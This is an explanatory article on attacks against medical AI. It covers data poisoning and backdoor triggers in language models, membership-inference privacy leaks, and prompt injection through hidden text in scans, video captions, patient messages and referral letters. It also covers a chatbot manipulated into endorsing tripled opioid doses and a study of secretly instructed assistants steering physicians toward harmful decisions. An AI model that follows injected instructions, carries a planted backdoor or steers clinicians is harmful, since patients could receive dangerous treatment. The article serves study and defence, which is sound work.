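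The device also has to respond safely to an alert. If it stops giving insulin, an attacker can cause harm by triggering alerts, since a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. Prompting the patient to do a finger-prick test is probably safer because it gives a separate measurement, which the attacker in these experiments could not change. But the patient has to be awake and willing to do the test, and many people use a continuous sensor to avoid finger pricks.

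## Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence a model's training does not need to alter a scan or a glucose reading later. Much of a language model's training text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, and a collection of medical images may come from dozens of hospitals.

### False vaccine articles in a language model

The best-known medical experiment appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Alber, Yang and colleagues, a team led from New York University, worked with the Pile, a widely used collection of training text that includes medical papers. They simulated the attack without publishing anything false on the web. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) explains that they put the misinformation directly into the dataset.

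The team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In a test on vaccines, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001 per cent, with misinformation from 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent. The figure is an increase, so it does not show how often the model gave harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the whole process as low-cost and technically simple.

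NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, mentions GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but only the companies that trained those models could have replaced their training text. A training set of 100 billion tokens would suit a model of about 5 billion parameters, by a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The leading commercial models are far larger.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks, perhaps because those benchmarks cover many areas of medicine and include few questions about vaccines. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark score would not have detected the poisoning.

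A real attacker would have to get the articles into the training data. One way, according to NYU Langone, is to post them shortly before a known date when software collects web pages for training. The text can be hidden in a page's code, where human visitors won't see it. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. TechSpot points out that the result also matters for misinformation already online, which enters training data without any attacker.

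Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their software compares the claims in each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. It flags claims that don't fit. The software works with any language model, runs on consumer hardware and caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a precision of 81.3 per cent, so nearly one flag in five was a false alarm. The paper's combined score, an F1 of 85.7 per cent, implies a precision closer to 80. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in ordinary use, where harmful answers should be rarer than in a test on poisoned models.

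For tools that look up documents or act on their own, hostile instructions in the retrieved text are often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

### How a model learns a backdoor

The vaccine attack had no trigger, so anyone who asked about vaccines might get a bad answer. The largest study of how much poisoned data a backdoor requires is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch.

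Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next more likely. The ordinary opening therefore teaches the model nothing unusual, but the random tokens teach it to produce gibberish after the trigger. The trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so training on clean documents does little to weaken this association, and the model writes normally when the trigger is absent.

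The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one, yet they had about the same effect on both. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models become easier targets, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places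 to insert them.

### When the count matters more than the share

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a trigger appeared. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. They fitted this equation to the results, with *n* for the total number of examples and *β* for the number of poisoned ones:

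success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

For a success rate of 80 per cent, the equation gives about 32 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and 37 when *n* is 100,000. These totals are lower than the measured ones, so the equation predicts exact numbers poorly. But it does reflect how little the amount of clean data matters, since a hundredfold increase requires only about five more poisoned examples.

A rare trigger is probably the easiest case for an attacker. False claims about vaccines are countered by accurate text on vaccines in the same dataset. More clean data means more of that accurate text, so the share of poisoned text may matter after all. Alber and colleagues got a modest rise in harmful answers using eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make a trigger reliably produce gibberish. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question, and Souly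 and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

Further training can weaken a backdoor. In the German test, another 50 to 100 examples of correct behaviour greatly weakened it, and similar training almost eliminated it from Pythia, an open model. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models, but they had inserted those backdoors during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in web text would survive the full training of a commercial product.

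### Borrowed measurements and constructed scenarios

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) apply these findings to all of medical AI in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They carried out no attacks themselves, but concluded from 41 security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care AI system whatever the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60 per cent.

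The paper's table of results contains less medical evidence than its labels imply. One row covers language models for "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but the tests used standard language datasets. The results for radiology and pathology networks come largely from the everyday pictures in CIFAR and ImageNet, with some medical images. The rows on federated learning and hospital scheduling describe simulations.

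Some of the references are doubtful too. The table cites a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues for language models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and 250 to 500 poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues describe that paper as an attack on a model called T5 with as few as 100 samples, and the sizes in the table match their own study much better. Abtahi and colleagues also write that several independent studies confirm that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, which is too strong a claim for language models. According to Souly and colleagues, none of the earlier fine-tuning attacks they reviewed, including Wan's, had examined the effect of changing the mix of clean and poisoned data.

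Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, an insider with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned X-rays to a set of a million, and the retrained model misses pneumonia in one demographic group. In another, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics and report scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months. AI scribes record the visits, and the health system later trains its models on those records. The recruits would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but the plan depends on them keeping it secret. A third scenario involves falsified records of past organ transplants.

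The researchers rate their confidence in five of the scenarios as medium and in three as low. No scenario gets their top rating, which requires direct support from studies relevant to health care. The detection times are also expert estimates, ranging from 6–12 months for the pneumonia attack to 3–5 years for the transplant attack.

Another weakness of the pneumonia scenario is that membership of a demographic group is not a rare trigger. Suppose 100,000 of the million X-rays come from the group, and 5 per cent of those show pneumonia. The training data would then contain 5,000 correctly labelled cases that contradict the 250 false ones. An insider could avoid this by adding an unusual mark to the poisoned images, but would then have to get the same mark onto patients' X-rays later. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many images an insider would need to harm a whole group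 of patients without marking their X-rays.

### A poisoned supplier

In the supply-chain scenario, an attacker uses 1,000 to 2,000 samples to poison a medical foundation model at the company that trains it, without needing an insider at any hospital. The company sells the model to 50 to 200 institutions, and the backdoor survives in all of them after they fine-tune the model for their own use. Each hospital sees only its own few odd results. Contracts may prevent hospitals from examining the model closely, and the supplier has a reason to deny any problem. Abtahi and colleagues compare this to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers compromised a software company's build process and reached thousands of its customers.

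Most of this is plausible. The weakest step is the backdoor surviving fine-tuning. Abtahi and colleagues cite work on backdoors designed to persist, but the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested mostly did not persist. A dishonest employee of the supplier would have an advantage, however, because they could test whether the backdoor survives before releasing the model.

Such an employee might not need to poison any data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false biomedical facts in a language model by changing 1.1 per cent of its parameters. The model then repeated those facts but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model needs to know both what data it was trained on and who has handled the file.

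Developing a model in-house only partly solves the problem. Abtahi and colleagues note that hospital teams usually start from someone else's foundation model, have less security expertise than a large company, and face the same risk from insiders. The researchers want regulators to require poisoning tests before approval. They say current rules lack specific requirements for adversarial testing, although an FDA draft and the EU's AI Act both name data poisoning as a threat.

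### Looking for disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues suggest detecting poisoned training data by running several different models on the same patients. Their system, MEDLEY, keeps the disagreements between models instead of averaging them away. It first records how often the models disagree in normal operation. If disagreement suddenly rises, staff investigate, especially if the rise is concentrated in one group of patients or around one kind of decision.

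Which models a hospital would compare depends on the attack it suspects. To catch the pneumonia attack, it would compare the current model with its two previous versions and with other companies' products. If only the new version labels X-rays from one group as healthy, someone may have tampered with the latest training data. If all the companies' models diverge from their older versions together, a real change in medical practice is more likely. To detect a poisoned supplier, the hospital would check whether one company's model diverges from the rest.

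Comparing models' outputs could work well against an attack that affects many patients, but a rare trigger would be much harder to notice. Abtahi and colleagues say expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5 per cent of cases. If models disagreed on 4 per cent of 10,000 scans, there would be about 400 disagreements, and that total could easily vary by 20 or more by chance. Ten extra cases from a backdoor would not stand out from that variation. A radiologist who reviewed every disagreement might still catch them individually, but would have to check about 400 scans to find ten.

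The models also have to be independent. Several companies may build on the same foundation model or train on the same public images, and a backdoor in that shared source could make all their products give the same wrong answer, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring. To check for independence, a hospital would need to know which foundation model and training data each product used, and suppliers may not disclose this.

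Nobody has tested MEDLEY against real poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the original framework, describe this use as theoretical and have not assessed how much computing power it would need or how many alerts it would produce. They propose it alongside other defenses. For a poisoned supplier, they mainly recommend tracking each model's origin, with adversarial testing before deployment.

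### Does privacy law hide poisoning?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law helps attackers avoid detection. To discover the scripted clinic visits, for example, an investigator would have to compare records across many patients and perhaps several hospitals. The US health privacy law (HIPAA) and the EU's general data protection law (GDPR) both restrict such comparisons. A hospital may also need evidence of an attack before it can justify searching for one.

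The researchers acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for health-care operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They say many hospitals avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. That is a real obstacle, but clearer advice from regulators might remove much of it without any change in the law. Nobody has measured whether privacy rules substantially delay detection, because there is no set of discovered attacks from which to calculate delays.

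Many useful checks need little or no outside patient data. A manufacturer can inspect the training images it holds, compare a new model with the old one, and test both on a trusted set of cases. A hospital can compare models on its own patients' data.

The argument is strongest for federated learning, because the organiser sees only each hospital's model updates and cannot inspect the images behind a suspicious one. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers evaded the usual filters by keeping malicious updates within the normal range. But here the obstacle to inspection is largely the technical design, which the hospitals chose so they would not have to share their records.

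### What a finished model reveals

Relaxing privacy protection to find poisoned data would put patients' privacy at risk, because trained models leak information about the patients in their training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured this leakage for individual patients in seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, ECGs and emergency-department records.

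Attackers use membership inference to find out whether a patient's record was in a model's training data. The attacker submits the record and checks the model's confidence, which is often slightly higher for cases it was trained on. Because the model may also be confident when a case is easy, the attacker uses reference models to estimate what confidence to expect with and without that record in the training data.

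For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore seen any given record and 100 had not. They converted each model's confidence into log-odds and calculated an AUC for every record:

AUC = Φ((*μ*in − *μ*out) / √(*σ*in² + *σ*out²))

Here *μ* is the average confidence and *σ* its standard deviation, for models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). The function Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. With invented averages of 3 and 2, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, the AUC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. An attacker would have a 92 per cent chance of telling a model trained with the record from one trained without it.

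A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because identifying one record is enough. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so this slightly inflates the scores of patients with many records. With 200 models, though, the noise is far too small to turn a guess into near-certainty.

In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable. By the usual measure, which pools all records, attacks performed about as well as guessing. A manufacturer that reported only the pooled figure could truthfully describe the risk as low even though an attacker could identify some patients almost every time.

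Larger models leaked more. On the skin photographs, no images had an AUC of 0.95 or higher with the smallest network. The proportion rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type, 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, and 1 in 10 with the same transformer and higher-resolution images. Size may not explain all of the increase, because the transformers belong to another family of network and the researchers used training settings tuned for the smallest model. The larger models were also much more accurate at diagnosis on this dataset, so a manufacturer would have a good reason to choose one that leaks more.

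The researchers also attacked two published chest X-ray models, using a third published model as their only reference, and got pooled AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training X-rays came from one hospital and the others from another, so these results may partly reflect differences between the hospitals. Knolle and colleagues reply that a real attacker would face the same kind of difference.

The attacker must already have the patient's record or part of it, which limits the harm. Learning that someone's X-ray helped train a chest model also reveals little, unless the training set was limited to one disease. In the emergency-department data, some patients remained highly vulnerable to an attacker who knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main symptoms and vital signs.

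Language models can also leak the contents of records. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that medical models can memorise and reproduce details about individual patients, and that rare sequences of text are the most exposed.

### The patients most at risk

Unusual patients were also the most exposed in the *Nature* study. Knolle and colleagues compared the most vulnerable 1 per cent of records in each dataset with the whole dataset. The table shows how overrepresented some groups were among those records.

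| Records | Excess among the most vulnerable 1% |
|---|---|
| Mammograms with a finding suspicious of cancer | +1,179% |
| Mammograms of extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| Emergency patients insured by Medicaid | +126% |
| Mammograms of almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |
| Mammograms with a benign finding | +60% |
| Black emergency patients | +31% |
| Emergency patients with cancer | +18% |

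An excess of 1,179 per cent means that roughly 13 per cent of the suspicious mammograms were among the most vulnerable 1 per cent. The model had learned only to estimate breast density and had never received the tumour findings.

Most of the large excesses involved groups that supplied less than a fifth of a dataset's records. A model has few similar cases to learn from for these patients, so it may fit their individual records more closely. But the correlation between group size and risk was weak to moderate, so size explains only part of the difference. Medicaid covers Americans with low incomes, and the model may have picked up on something else these patients have in common.

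Federated learning does not prevent this leak, because the attack works on the finished model. Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access controls or differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise during training. In their tests, stronger privacy settings reduced the risk. At the strongest setting, the risk for a few patients still exceeded the theoretical limit, because the guarantee covered single records and these patients had contributed several. The researchers therefore want the guarantee to cover all of a patient's records together.

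The noise can reduce accuracy, especially for rare diseases, although Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which the loss was small. Hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted the method, according to Physics World (2026). The method might also make poisoning less effective, since it limits how much a single false record can affect the model. However, the guarantee weakens with each additional record an attacker controls, so it would be very weak against 250 of them.

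## Hidden instructions to medical language models

An attacker needs access to a model's training data to poison it. Prompt injection works on a language model that is already trained, and requires only a way to put text into its input. Hospitals and patients give these models a lot of text that others wrote, such as referral letters, test reports and web pages.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

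Most software can handle commands and data separately. A hospital database can receive a search command and a patient's surname through different channels, so it never runs the surname as a command, even if the surname looks like one. A language model instead receives instructions and documents as a single sequence of tokens and calculates the next token from all of it.

Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority. This makes the model less likely to follow a hostile sentence in a document, but no fixed rule prevents it from doing so. The model also cannot ignore the contents of a letter it has to summarize. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, argue that injection exploits the basic way these models take in information, so the problem is probably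 fundamental and hard to fix.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* illustrates direct injection with a user who gets a poorly secured hospital tool to list all patients with HIV. It treats jailbreaking as a related but distinct attack, in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards with role-play or hypothetical questions.

According to *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), Greshake and colleagues defined indirect injection in 2023. The user is usually the victim of this kind of attack. A hospital can restrict who uses its software, but an indirect attacker doesn't need an account and only has to put instructions in a document that the software will eventually read.

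### Unsafe advice in simulated consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often injected text made general-purpose models recommend something dangerous. The team, based in South Korea, wrote 12 scenarios, and five clinicians agreed on a risk level for each.

Every conversation had six turns. The simulated patient described a complaint, received an assessment and asked for treatment. The model made its main recommendation in the fourth turn, the patient asked about safety in the fifth, and the model gave follow-up advice in the sixth. In the attacked conversations, software added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment. For moderate and high risks, this text used the patient's details to make the harmful recommendation seem reasonable. For extremely high risks, it contained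 invented guidelines or research reviews credited to reputable sources.

The researchers ran each scenario three times on three small commercial models, which gave 108 attacked conversations. Another 108 without the hidden text served as controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations, or 94.4 per cent.

| Risk level | Harmful recommendations | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
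| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes, high blood pressure or an infection in pregnancy | 27 of 27 |
| High | Red ginseng during cancer treatment or for bleeding from the bowel; oxycodone, an opioid, for a severe cough with or without fever | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | Oxycodone for a tension headache or toothache; the opioid meperidine with an antidepressant that makes it dangerous; thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy; methotrexate and ginseng in pregnancy | 42 of 45 |

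The paper's text swaps the last two results, giving 33 of 36 for the extremely high risks. But that level had five scenarios, each run nine times, for a total of 45 runs. The six failed attacks also fit the table, since three involved thalidomide and three involved coughs or flu-like illness.

All six failures came from one model, Claude 3 Haiku, which never recommended thalidomide in this part of the study. It was also the least likely to repeat the harmful advice in the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

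| Model | Unsafe in the fourth turn | Unsafe in the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 | 75 of 108 |

One passage of the paper reports unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 control conversations, but another reports only one, in an opioid scenario. Both numbers are far below 102, so the main result stands. The results from later turns call for more caution. In the opioid scenarios, the models gave inappropriate advice in the sixth turn in 18 of 36 attacked conversations, but they also gave mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of 36 controls. Much of the apparent persistence may therefore be unrelated to the attack.

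In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three leading models, using only the thalidomide scenario. This time the hidden text came before the patient's first message, as if malicious code in the browser had inserted it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four of five. In its other run, Claude first referred to the injected material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the controls.

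Five runs per model are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that worked 70 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in six. But the result shows that the newer models' safeguards were not reliable, even for a drug well known for causing birth defects.

The attacker in both experiments can rewrite the patient's messages, for example through a malicious browser extension. This attacker might also be able to change the answer on the screen directly, but injection has the advantage that the model will often defend the false advice when the patient asks about it. The researchers tested the underlying models with no clinician overseeing the advice, so a medical product with its own checks might do better.

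### Writing hidden in scans and surgical video

Vision-language models can read words in the images they interpret. Clusmann and colleagues used this to hide cancers from four such models. They took images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides, and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

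The researchers put the instruction in the text of the request, in the image or in the one just before it. The table shows the percentage of lesions each model missed across all 594 attacks.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were in tiny or low-contrast letters that a person could easily overlook. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many lesions with these letters as with large, obvious ones. Low contrast made the attack much less effective against the Claude models, reducing Claude 3 Opus's miss rate from 69 to 14 per cent.

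Hiding a written instruction in a medical image is much simpler than changing its pixels along a gradient. The attacker must be able to edit the image but doesn't need the model's parameters or a surrogate model. An English instruction might work on any model that can read English, whereas pixel noise built on one network may fail on another. Hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics on discs or through servers, so an attacker could alter an image before it arrived.

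Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, extended the idea to video. They showed four models 100 clips and set them eight kinds of task, such as finding a needle left in the abdomen or a polyp in the bowel. The attack was a caption that looked like the output of another detection system and gave the wrong answer. With the caption on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, and from 70 to 16 per cent for Qwen 2.5-VL. A caption in only the first frame lowered Gemini's accuracy to 71 per cent and Qwen's to 39 per cent.

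In further tests on bleeding, the false caption could make models miss blood or report blood that wasn't there. Qwen correctly classified 70 per cent of the clips without bleeding before the attack and 3 per cent during it. A subtler caption, which imitated readings from surgical equipment, had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro but cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 80 to 50 per cent. A surgeon might overlook such a caption. However, these tests used only ten 30-second clips of each kind, and real operations last hours.

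Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in February 2026, but the newest model they tested was a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clusmann and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also tested no models released in 2026, so the three groups' percentages may not apply to the models hospitals could buy by the end of that year.

### False statements without an instruction

The captions in the surgical videos contained a false statement but no instruction, and the models' answers matched the caption instead of what the video showed. Zhang and colleagues call this prompt injection, but the stricter definition of prompt injection requires the model to follow the text as an instruction, so under that definition it is misinformation. Lee and colleagues' invented guidelines combine prompt injection and misinformation.

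A Mount Sinai team led by Eyal Klang and Girish Nadkarni studied false medical statements without hidden instructions, in work that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, the researchers tested 20 language models on health myths from Reddit, 300 short cases written by physicians, and real hospital discharge summaries with one invented recommendation each. Over more than a million prompts, the models accepted the false information about 32 per cent of the time. The rate was almost 47 per cent for hospital notes and 9 per cent for Reddit posts.

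The models accepted false claims most often in the documents a hospital would give them. They were also more likely to agree when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. Models differed widely. OpenAI's were the least susceptible, while the worst accepted up to 63.6 per cent of false claims.

Other researchers have studied how users influence models. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, tested 21 versions of eight leading models and found that helpful and misleading comments from clinicians could steer a model toward accurate or harmful decisions. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, connect false medical information with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user.

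Hidden instructions and false statements need different defences. A perfect instruction filter would remove a hidden command to leave an allergy out of a summary. But if a referral letter falsely states that the patient has no allergies, the filter has no command to remove, and even a model that ignores every instruction in a document would repeat the error. To catch it, the software would have to compare the letter with the rest of the record. An attacker blocked by the filter could therefore insert false statements instead, and honest mistakes in patients' notes would also get through.

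### How well the defences worked

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences. They told the models to answer ethically, used a second copy of the model to check the first copy's answer for manipulation, and combined the two. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy received the same altered image, so the hidden instruction could influence it too.

The ethical prompt did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the attack's success from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent, not far above the 17 per cent of lesions the model missed without an attack. The researchers credit Anthropic's alignment training, which may be right, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Because the defence worked on only one of the four models, hospitals would also need to retest it whenever they changed models.

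Step-by-step reasoning about the surgical videos had mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before answering, Qwen's accuracy under attack rose from 42 to 67 per cent, while o4-mini-high's fell from 50 to 37. The false caption often affected the intermediate assessments as well as the final answer. The researchers suggest checking each video frame for unexpected text before passing it to the model, but they have not tested this.

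Warnings may work better against false statements. In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), researchers wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test. A one-line caution in the prompt cut the errors "dramatically", according to the lead author in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*. Such a caution is easy to add, but it may help less with a plausible wrong dose of a real drug, which is harder to doubt than an invented test.

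How a defence is tested matters here as much as it did for image classifiers. *NetInjectBench* (2026) notes that attacks adapted to published defences have already bypassed several of them. Lee and colleagues recommend checking inputs, monitoring outputs and comparing several models, but did not measure how much any of these would have helped in their own experiment. Output checks have the advantage that they can catch a dangerous recommendation however it arose. The software that Alber and colleagues built against poisoned models compares answers with a database of medical facts, so it might also catch a recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy, but it would not detect an allergy missing from a summary.

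### Do doctors notice?

Many hospitals would rely on a doctor to catch bad advice from an AI assistant. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) reports a randomised experiment on what happens when the assistant works against that doctor.

The researchers recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions. The physicians worked through anonymised cases, making decisions about diagnosis and treatment while consulting a model. Each physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

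| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |

The percentages cover the 2,485 decisions in which the model tried to influence the physician. After adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant. Only two physicians in the whole study said they suspected systematic steering.

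The study compared the compromised assistant with one that pushed physicians towards the right answer, so it probably exaggerates the harm relative to having no assistant. Physicians working alone might have made harmful choices more than 2 per cent of the time. The researchers also wrote the harmful instructions into the model's setup, so the result shows what a fully compromised assistant can do, but not how easily an outsider could compromise one with a sentence in a referral letter.

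Physicians did better in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 228 American critical care physicians made six difficult treatment decisions with advice from an imperfect AI system. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8 per cent of the time if they had always followed the advice.

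The results most likely differ because the sepsis system made ordinary errors and produced no arguments for them, while Barrit's model could generate arguments that served a harmful goal and respond to a physician's doubts. Barrit's result is therefore a better guide to models that an attacker controls than the sepsis result, which is more relevant to models that make ordinary errors.

Ordinary errors can also mislead doctors. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

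Experience does seem to help in some settings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. This need not conflict with Barrit's result, because all of Barrit's participants were physicians with relevant expertise, so the study could not compare them with beginners. Patients using a chatbot at home, like those in Lee's scenarios, have even less knowledge to judge its answers.

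### Agents that act on medical records

An agent is a language model that can use other software, for instance to search a record or order a test. Suppose a hospital asks one to prepare a patient's discharge. The agent requests the referral letter, which the software adds to the model's input. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to cancel a follow-up scan, the model may issue that command and the software may carry it out. A doctor reading a summary may spot an error in it, but might never look for a scan that is no longer on the list.

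*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports that GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24 per cent of cases on InjecAgent, an early benchmark. InjecAgent placed the hostile text only in the result of the agent's first action. The benchmark was not medical, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Tests of medical language models have so far concentrated on what the models say. *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 test cases on topics such as dosing and triage, puts the hostile text either in the user's message or in a document the model retrieves. Across 13 models, a larger share of the failures caused by retrieved documents were of moderate rather than high severity. A count of successful attacks can therefore be a poor measure of the harm they would do. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues gave clinical models fake guidelines through a tool,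 which again tests whether a model accepts false information.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes an agent that interviews simulated patients. The researchers wrote 11 adversarial prompts, some of them prompt injections, to check that the program playing the patient would not reveal the diagnosis. Those tests don't show whether a hostile note could misdirect the agent playing the doctor. None of these studies attacked an agent connected to a working hospital's records.

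The safest approach is probably to limit what an agent can do. An agent with read-only access cannot cancel a scan, even if a letter contains an instruction to do so, although it can still write a false summary. *NetInjectBench* tests whether agents that manage computer networks will act when the only permission appears in untrusted text. For actions that change the record, a hospital could guard against this by having the record system, not the model, check that a doctor has approved the order. A sentence in a letter claiming that a consultant has agreed would then have no effect. However, the doctor could still be relying on a false summary from the agent when approving the order.

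### Doctronic's prescription chatbot

In December 2025, Utah started a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. This was the first time an AI system could legally take part in routine renewals in the United States, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The security company Mindgard then tested Doctronic's public chatbot, which is separate from the version Utah uses, and shared its report with Axios.

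Mindgard gave the chatbot fake regulatory updates during a conversation. The chatbot then stated that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and treated methamphetamine as an unrestricted medicine. Most of these changes lasted only one session. But the altered dose could enter a clinical note that the system passes to a human clinician for approval, according to SC Media. A direct injection by one user could therefore mislead someone else later.

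Mindgard said it contacted Doctronic on 23 January 2026 and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that request too. Mindgard sells tools for finding such weaknesses (MedCity News, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in the story. However, Doctronic's published reply did not dispute that the chatbot had produced these answers.

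Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and continuously runs its own adversarial tests. He said that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions nationwide before authorisation, and that all Doctronic programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, whatever appears in a conversation or note. If those rules work as he describes, Mindgard's most alarming example could not have led to a prescription. His reply does not establish what would happen with a false note about a permitted drug.

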